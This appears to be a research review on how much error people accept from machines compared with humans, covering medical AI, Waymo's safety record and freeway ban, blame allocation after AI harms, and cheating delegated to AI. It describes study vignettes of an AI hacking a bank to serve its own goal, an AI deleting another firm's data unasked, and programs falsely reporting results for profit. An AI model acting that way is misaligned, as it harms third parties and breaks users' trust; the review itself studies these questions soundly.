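Hospitals and transport regulators have to decide in advance how many mistakes a machine may make. When researchers ask people to set this limit, they typically say the machine should make fewer errors than the humans it would replace. Their answers range from about a quarter fewer errors to none at all. People may not apply these limits in practice, since passengers in US cities take more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week.

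### Medical errors

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden in 2025. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency care, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. Respondents learned how well humans do each task, then gave the most cases an AI should be allowed to miss and the most patients it should be allowed to refer unnecessarily.

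In the chest pain example, a nurse refers 84 of every 100 patients who have an emergency. Physicians wanted the AI to refer 95, and the public wanted it to refer all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need a referral, and both groups wanted the AI to refer only 50.

These two demands conflict. Suppose an AI gives each patient a risk score and refers everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies but also sends more healthy people to hospital. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could catch every serious illness by calling everyone sick, but would then be useless. To satisfy the Swedish public, a developer would need a system that distinguishes emergencies from healthy people much better than the nurse can.

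The survey is weaker evidence of a double standard than it looks. It compares what people want from an AI with what a nurse achieves, and someone who wants an AI to catch every heart attack may want the same from a nurse. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe what happened when their radiology department in Copenhagen began using an AI program to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays. The program got its first patient wrong, and the team were surprised at how sceptical this made them. At a meeting in February 2022, they asked colleagues what error rate would be acceptable for human readers of these X-rays, and then what rate would be acceptable for an AI. The average answers were 11.3% for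 humans and 6.8% for AI.

In an earlier test, human readers made errors on 10–14% of knees and the program on 13%. So the error rate the staff accepted from humans was close to the readers' actual rate, while the rate they accepted from AI was about half the program's. A hospital that enforced both standards would reject a program that performs about as well as its own staff.

This was an informal phone poll of 45 people, some of them secretaries. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one respondent who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size.

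Some patients care less about who makes the decision. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes a conjoint analysis, in which people rank imaginary services that differ in several ways at once, to show researchers how much each feature matters. Patients with this eye disease cared most about the error rate and about having a second reader check the result. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little, and which of them did the checking made almost no difference. Some patients wrote that nobody should use AI at all, but their comments did not match the rankings.

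Professionals can demand low error rates from an AI even when it only advises them. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI's error rate would have to match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard most dermatologists would not meet themselves.

The way researchers ask the question probably explains part of the difference. Respondents asked to name a single acceptable error rate can demand perfection without giving anything up. The patients had to weigh accuracy against other things they wanted, as did the British welfare claimants who accepted more wrongful refusals in return for a faster decision. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even a modestly accurate system can be worth having if it eases workloads or lets more people get care.

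### Four to five times as safe

For self-driving cars, the best-known figure comes from Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. They never asked anyone how many times safer a self-driving car should be. They inferred it from separate groups, who rated either human-driven or self-driving traffic:

1. Participants read a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether each was easy or hard to accept.
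2. For each risk, the researchers calculated the share of participants who found it easy to accept or fully acceptable. The share fell as the risk rose, and they fitted a curve to it.
3. They read the curve backwards to find the risk that a given share of people, such as half, would accept.
4. They divided the acceptable risk for human drivers by the acceptable risk for self-driving cars.

In South Korea, half of the participants accepted about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving but only 0.22 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.5. Averaged over a range of acceptance levels, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, which Liu and colleagues round to four to five. The gap was smaller for injuries, with ratios of 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

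| Who set the standard | Human figure | Standard for the machine | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish physicians, chest pain | Nurse misses 16 in 100 emergencies | 5 in 100 | 3.2 |
| Swedish public, chest pain | Nurse misses 16 in 100 emergencies | 0 in 100 | No finite number |
| Danish radiology staff, knee X-rays | Staff accept 11.3% errors | 6.8% errors | 1.7 |
| South Koreans, road deaths | Half accept 1 per 100,000 a year | 0.22 per 100,000 | 4.5 |
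| Chinese, road deaths | Half accept 0.21 per 100,000 a year | 0.05 per 100,000 | 4.2 |

The last two rows imply that, by their own stated standards, people should reject the traffic they already have. South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half of the participants said they would accept from human drivers. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. They put up with this because they need to get around, much as Fischhoff and Slovic's respondents lived with risks they considered too high. People apply the stated standard to self-driving cars but not to human driving, because it is already established.

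In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride in either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving taxi, described as having the average safety record of all human drivers. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving taxi. Their lower trust in it explained the difference, but their greater fear of it did not. People may therefore demand a safer machine partly because they don't quite believe the safety figure they are given. If so, the "four to five times" includes a margin for doubt.

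### Believing that one drives better than average

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) gives another explanation: most people compare a self-driving car with themselves, and they overestimate how well they drive.

In the first study, 1,745 Americans estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they do. The median answer was 66%. One group also gave the minimum safety they would require before riding in a self-driving car, and another group did the same for riding with a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who thought their own driving was safer demanded more safety.

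To see how the belief becomes a threshold, take a woman who gives the median answer, and suppose that the average human driver has 4.06 crashes per million miles (a real figure for several US cities). She believes that her own rate is 34% of that, or 1.38. The choices then look like this to her:

- A car that is 10% safer than average has 3.65 crashes per million miles, which she thinks is 2.6 times her own rate.
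- A car that is 50% safer has 2.03, still about one and a half times her own.
- A car has to be 66% safer, or about three times as safe as the average driver, just to match her.
- If she wants the car to be twice as safe as she is, it has to be 83% safer, or nearly six times as safe as the average driver.

Each step is reasonable given her belief, but if she is an average driver, turning down the car that is 50% safer doubles her risk of a crash.

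The 66% is more plausible than it sounds, because most people are safer than the average if a few terrible drivers cause most of the accidents. If eight of ten drivers have one crash each and the other two have sixteen each, the average is four, and the eight are each 75% safer than that. Partly for this reason, Shariff and colleagues ran a second study in which 896 Americans ranked themselves against other drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, however crashes are distributed, but the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

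Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because people who overrate their own driving should expect as much of a human stranger as of a machine. In the second study, people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human at every level of safety but the lowest. That exception seems to come from enthusiasts, since nineteen people would have ridden in a self-driving car as dangerous as the worst 1% of drivers, and only one would have ridden with such a human.

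In the third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tried to lower people's safety demands by correcting their inflated view of their own driving. They told half the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, using driving as an example. These participants ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for everyone else, and they demanded less of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars didn't reliably change. Across the study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

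That result weakens the overconfidence explanation for machines in particular. People who rated themselves highly did demand more from self-driving cars, but this may be because some people put every slider near the top. A single page of text could also have lowered people's self-ratings without changing how they feel when driving. Either way, telling people that they drive worse than they think seems unlikely to persuade them to buy a driverless car.

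Shariff and colleagues also suspect that promises of safety can backfire. They describe research on "betrayal aversion", the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people hurts them. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second leaves roughly half as many people unprotected or harmed. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may get the same reaction when one kills somebody.

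### The safety record of robotaxis

Until recently, these demands were about hypothetical cars. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has now published its safety record for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for its benchmark of human drivers. That is 82% fewer, which makes the cars 5.6 times as safe by this measure. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

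The company chose the methods, though it publishes its data for others to check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Companies such as Waymo have had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included doubtful cases, which makes the driverless cars look worse.

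From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles in four cities, and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, which makes its cars about three times as safe. For crashes causing injury, the rates were 0.28 and 1.49, which makes them about five times as safe. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be just low enough for the woman in the example above, who believed her own rate was 1.38.

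IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes its president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The limits are these:

- **Freeways:** Neither comparison includes them. Waymo carried no driverless passengers there during the IIHS study period, and its own benchmark covers only surface streets.
- **Deaths:** Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but at the human rate it would have had only about one. An average human driver would get through that distance without a fatal crash about a third of the time.
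- **Empty cars:** Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure.
- **The benchmark:** The average human includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful driver would be harder to beat.
- **Place:** Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

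Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that today's Waymo car may not behave like the one that drove many of those miles, because the company keeps changing its software (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). He also thinks that being safer than humans won't be enough for robotaxis to expand, and says "it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

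The caveats matter less for injury crashes on city streets than for deaths or freeway driving. Only a very large error could account for the whole fivefold difference in injury crashes on city streets, and two teams using different methods both found such a difference. The data so far settle very little about deaths or freeway driving.

### Riding anyway

According to Sataua, Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. This ridership is more consistent with what people say in surveys than it may seem. On injury crashes, Waymo already exceeds Liu and colleagues' ratios of 2.4 and 4.0. Someone who insists on a car 80% safer than the average driver could take a Waymo without contradicting herself.

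Few passengers are likely to have checked the crash statistics. They may ride because a friend did and was fine, or because the car arrived first. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who start out anxious but soon feel comfortable, and in Peng Liu's field experiment, riding in a semi-automated car increased trust.

The number of rides also doesn't show how many people refuse, because it includes only trips by people who chose to ride. Half a million rides could come from a much smaller number of regular passengers. To test whether people really hold machines to the standards they state, someone would have to offer a service only 10% safer than human drivers and see who rides, and Waymo's safety record is too good for that.

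### The cat and the freeway ban

Passengers accept a risk for themselves, but neighbours and officials react to incidents. In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Neighbours built a shrine outside the shop. Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, called for letting local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate there.

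Human drivers run over cats too, and it is hard to imagine a politician responding with a vote on whether people may drive. In that respect the reaction to KitKat's death looks like a double standard. But KitKat was a local favourite, and a human driver who killed him might also have become hated in the neighbourhood. People angry at a human driver want that driver punished, whereas some people angry about KitKat wanted every driverless car off the streets. This is a single anecdote, though, and Waymo's cars kept running.

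California had much stronger grounds for its decision a year later. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo said that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

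A viral video captured the encounter with the Highway Patrol. Someone who sees a double standard here can point out that nobody was hurt, that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and that humans also drive into roadworks by mistake. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, had warned against this kind of reaction in July. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that regulators and the public should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident.

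But such incidents happened repeatedly. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Similar incidents led to a restriction in May 2026, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country while it made corrections. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, from July, links to news that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and its cars drove into construction zones again. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV imposed the ban because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective actions.

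The good crash record isn't evidence against this complaint, because the comparisons behind it leave out freeways. Even a good freeway average wouldn't rule out a dangerous fault that rarely comes up, and a regulator can be pleased with the average and still want that fault fixed.

The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a car had a 2% chance of killing a worker each time it entered a construction zone, ten such incidents would still pass without a death about 82% of the time. Regulators should act on a known fault before someone dies.

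The restriction was also narrow, covering only freeways, so Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that it will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the order applies only in California, so Waymo itself chose to pause freeway service nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) adds that Waymo had been operating on freeways in only five of its 13 areas.

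For these reasons, the ban looks mostly like a proper response to a repeated and uncorrected fault. The fair comparison is with another institution, such as a bus company whose drivers kept entering closed lanes after it had promised to retrain them. A regulator who banned Waymo's cars but let that company carry on would be holding the machine to a stricter standard, and the case against the DMV would need evidence of such leniency. Data on how often human drivers enter closed lanes would also help, since a ban would be harder to defend if Waymo's cars did so less often.

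### The cost of waiting

A stricter threshold can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer car off the road. Shariff and colleagues summarise a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves estimated that the earlier start would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years.

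The basic arithmetic is simple:

deaths avoided per year = annual road deaths × share of driving that switches × reduction in risk

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018. If self-driving cars did a tenth of all driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they were 80% safer, or five times as safe, they would prevent about 2,960.

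Suppose a regulator insists on the five-times standard, and the cars take ten years to improve steadily from 10% safer to 80% safer. Over that time they would have been 45% safer on average, so allowing them from the start would have prevented about 16,650 deaths (37,000 × 0.1 × 0.45 × 10). RAND's figure is much larger because it covers a longer period and far wider use. It also allows for self-driving cars improving faster once they are on the road and collecting data, which further increases the number of deaths caused by waiting.

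Proving that a car meets the standard also takes time. A fleet five times as safe as the human drivers in the IIHS study would have 4.4 fatal crashes per billion miles. It would have to drive about 680 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was that safe. Waymo's total in June 2026 was 271 million miles. If a regulator demanded this proof before allowing the cars on the road, the company could not provide it, because it would need permission to drive those miles.

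The estimate of 16,650 lives depends on people accepting cars that are only slightly safer, and the surveys suggest that many wouldn't. Liu et al. and Shariff et al. warn that an early launch could lead to crashes that put people off for years. Launching a year early at 10% safer avoids 370 deaths. If the launch provokes a backlash that delays the much safer cars by a year, that would mean 2,960 more deaths, eight times as many as the early launch avoids. On these numbers, the early launch is worthwhile only if the chance of such a backlash is below one in eight.

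Nobody knows what that chance is, but it isn't negligible. Teoh and colleagues point out that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. One was Uber's fatal crash in 2018. In the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Waymo carried on, and in the 18 months from January 2025 it drove more than four times as many driverless miles as in all the years before.

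## How blame is divided among the system, its user, the company and the victim

Courts can't punish a machine or make it pay damages, so when one harms someone, only a person or a company can be held legally responsible. People who blame the machine don't always transfer that blame to the company behind it, and they often shift some of it to the machine's user or even the victim.

### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

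In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that machines that learn weaken this control. Suppose a hospital program learns from each patient how much insulin to give. After a year, it follows a rule that nobody wrote, and it gives a patient a fatal dose. The programmers couldn't have predicted the rule, the nurses had no way to check it, and the program can't be held responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap because no person seems a fitting target of blame for the harm.

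Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the aircraft really chose its own target, Sparrow argued, blaming the programmers would be as unfair as blaming parents for what their adult children do. Blaming the commanding officer would also be unfair, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. One reply is that an officer who sends out an unpredictable weapon risks other people's lives and is to blame for taking that risk, whatever the weapon does.

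John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separates compensation from punishment. If a factory robot kills a worker, an insurer can pay her family even if nobody did anything wrong. But the family may also want to see someone punished, and an engineer who took every reasonable precaution doesn't deserve that. Danaher called this a retribution gap, and worried that people would punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

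In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but they charged the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators faulted both the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's safety culture.

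Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher mainly asked whom it would be fair to blame, while Elish described whom people do blame. All four could be right if people blame the nearest human even when nobody deserves it.

### An AI that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested how people divide causation and blame between an AI and its user. In their story, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. What the user, Henry Brown, had told it varied:

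- **Misuse:** Brown ordered the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts.
- **Misalignment, with a goal from the user:** Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank.
- **Misalignment, with the AI's own goal:** Brown mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. The AI inferred that money would increase its own influence, and hacked the bank to get some.

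About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one version, then rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100.

| Version | Brown as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asked for money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentioned his campaign | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When Brown ordered the crime, participants mostly blamed him, even though the AI did the hacking. They blamed the AI more when it chose the method, but whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment with a consistent result, in which participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, but blamed a non-autonomous robot only about as much as environmental factors.

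Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for another 160 people, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. This makes it possible to compare blame for a human and an AI that did the same thing:

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
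| Chose to hack the bank, and did so | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 points more blame in every role. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. An AI that decides to rob a bank gets more blame than the user who asked it for money, but less than a human who makes the same decision.

Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced blame for the user. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered that the AI could plan attacks on banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave Brown a blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had skipped proper security tests, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants blamed Brown less than when the story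 had no developer, even though the shopping trip was a new lapse. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

Carro and Lagnado found a similar effect when they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed both parts of the AI without blaming Brown less.

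Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible when the AI acted autonomously. But Matthias was concerned with harms that occur even when everyone has been careful, and the developer in these stories ignored or skipped safety tests. Ratings also can't establish who deserves blame. The version in which Brown only mentioned his campaign is closer to a real gap, and participants still rated his blame at 49. They may have felt that some human had to share the blame, as Elish's account would suggest, or they may have been reluctant to put the slider near zero.

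### Drivers with no time to react and passengers with no wheel

After a long stretch of only watching, drivers of partly automated cars find it hard to take over at once when the automation fails. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public makes allowances for this. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer.

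In the path model of blame, someone who is less able to prevent a harm should get less blame for it. Participants may have put more weight on the driver's duty to watch the road, which stays the same even when automation makes it harder to fulfil. That would make these drivers a clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone. This explanation also fits the shared-control experiments, in which people blamed the human more than the machine when both made a mistake.

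People assign passengers in driverless cars some of the blame for accidents, even though the passengers aren't driving. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants judged the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. In each case the vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way, and the person being judged had no control over it. Participants held both the owner and the driverless taxi's passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi's passenger. The result was the same in China and South Korea, and even when the driverless car was empty.

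Participants expected people using driverless cars to foresee what might happen, but didn't think they had more control. It is strange to blame a passenger for this if driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's do on city streets, because choosing one is then the more careful decision. Passengers in driverless taxis may get more blame than those in ordinary taxis partly because there is no driver to blame. This difference is relative, so participants didn't necessarily think the passenger was mainly at fault.

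### What jurors did with the AI's share

Juries in real trials can't assign fault to an AI system, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know where that fault goes instead. They recruited 199 people in the US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared recordings of her pretending to be a kidnap victim. A scammer used one to extract money from her husband.
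- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the AI's warning to see a doctor first. The fasting damaged his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An author emailed his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploaded it to a chatbot for feedback. The company trained the chatbot on the file, other users extracted passages from it, and the author lost his book deal.
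- **Data loss:** Two business owners shared a server. One asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted the other's records.

Jurors first learned that fault in law depends on whether someone was careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether it was foreseeable. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

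In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The rest gave it none, although the form offered that option. Jurors faulted the AI most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of judgements) and the data loss (37%), where the company's system had contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave none to the company. Others thought the company should have controlled the AI's behaviour.

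Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day were more capable of planning or feeling were not reliably more inclined to blame the AI in the stories. Joo, by contrast, found that people blame an AI more if its mind seems human-like. But Joo's participants judged the mind of the AI in the story, while these jurors judged the systems they used themselves.

#### One allocation in two rounds

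For the leaked manuscript, one juror first gave the author 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. After the researchers removed the AI, the juror gave the author 25%, the company 30% and the editor 45%. The company's share fell even though the AI it had built could no longer be blamed.

Two other jurors started with the same division. One added the AI's 15% to the company's share. The other, who wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion.

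These choices could make a large difference to the author. Under a rule called comparative negligence, a court reduces his compensation by his own share of the fault. What he can collect of the rest depends on a second rule. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, the author can collect everything he is owed from any defendant at fault. If the editor has no money, the company would pay:

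| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Author / company / editor | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled up all three shares | 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Gave the author and editor more | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

With the juror in the last row, the author gets $25,000 less under proportionate liability, and $15,000 less under joint and several liability, than with the juror who made the company absorb the AI's fault. Joint and several liability protects him when jurors shift blame to an editor who can't pay, but not when they shift it to him. A few US states bar a victim with any fault from recovering damages, so there the author would get nothing in all three rows.

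#### How often blame moved to the user or victim

Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 judgements. In 71 of these (73%), the victim's or the user's share rose noticeably when the AI was no longer an option. This count includes the juror who scaled up all three shares. If only rises beyond such scaling count, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The total is 95 because two jurors had given the AI all the fault, so they had no other shares to scale up.

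The 73% is a fair measure of how often someone other than the company took on part of the AI's fault. The 27% is a better guide to how often jurors turned against the user or victim, since scaling up the remaining shares may just be the obvious way to make them add up to 100. US courts usually scale up the shares in the same way when one party can't pay. The two figures fall to about 18% and 7% as a proportion of all 389 judgements that Nguyen and colleagues analysed.

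Some jurors may also have changed their answers because they reconsidered. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so it is hard to know how much the answers would have changed anyway. In two of the stories the company had not contributed to the harm, so a juror who moved the AI's fault to someone else may have been correcting a mistake. Stedtler and Leventi mention that people also blame victims because a harm looks more predictable to those who already know it happened.

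The path model was much better at predicting which party would get more fault than how much fault each would get. When one party had contributed to the harm and had more of a duty or ability to prevent it than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if jurors' shares were shuffled at random. When two parties were alike in these respects, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. Two juries that agreed about what everyone did could therefore still award very different sums.

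### Who should pay for the AI's share

There are good legal arguments for assigning the AI's share of the blame to the company. Employers already pay for harm that their employees cause at work. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. If courts treated AI systems differently, a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. One juror reached much the same conclusion without any legal argument: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

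Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under such a rule, jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers taught jurors various liability rules and showed them the payments that would follow from their answers. Jurors changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements under rules with a sharp threshold, and in 3 of 131 without one. One juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to get any money. But no real victim was waiting for compensation, so jurors in actual trials might be more tempted to change their answers.

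The proposal would not help when all the extra blame goes to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements. It could also be hard on small companies, which might have to pay for harm that was mostly a user's fault.

The Colorado General Assembly chose a narrower approach in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill replaces a 2024 AI law that, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the state never implemented. It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. If someone sues for unlawful discrimination over such a decision, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer (the organisation that used the software).

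Suppose an employer uses a hiring program that discriminates against older applicants, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the employer owes $70,000 and the developer owes $30,000. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, so if the developer goes bankrupt, the applicant can collect the developer's $30,000 from the employer only if existing law allows it.

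Other parts of the act make it harder for companies to avoid blame:

- An employer can't defend itself by arguing that the software made the decision.
- The act gives courts no new grounds for assigning part of the fault to the applicant.
- A developer can't use a contract to make the employer pay for the developer's own part in the discrimination. This protection doesn't apply if the employer used the program in a way the developer never intended or advertised, and the developer had met its own duties under the act. The developer isn't liable under the act for such uses either.

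None of this would have helped the author whose novel leaked, because the fault rule applies only to discrimination. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products released from 9 December 2026, are much broader. They treat AI systems as products, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, and companies that are liable for the same damage can each be made to pay for all of it.

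## What happens when people delegate to AI and oversee it

How people divide blame after a harm can affect what others do beforehand. A manager who expects people to put some of the blame on an AI system has less reason to give it honest instructions. A doctor who expects jurors to punish her for disagreeing with AI has a reason to follow it, even when she thinks it is wrong.

### Cheating through a machine

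People cheat much more when they can do it through a machine without spelling out the lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent per point reported, so a 1 earned one cent and a 6 earned six. Reporting all ten rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

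In the first study, 597 people in the US either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of these methods:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| Program following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
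| Program trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they want to see themselves as honest. That is harder for someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 than for someone who turns a dial towards profit and leaves the false reporting to the program.

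The 15% figure probably makes people look less honest than they are. The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch from there counted as a partial cheat. But the main pattern also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported, and changing the labels on the dial made little difference. At most 25 cents was at stake, so the experiment can't show how a manager would behave with a bonus and a career to think about.

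Vague instructions may also reduce the user's blame. In the bank-hacking story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants blamed the user much less if he had only asked the AI to make money quickly than if he had ordered the crime. A sales director who tells an AI agent to hit a target without asking how could therefore benefit from its dishonesty and get less blame for it.

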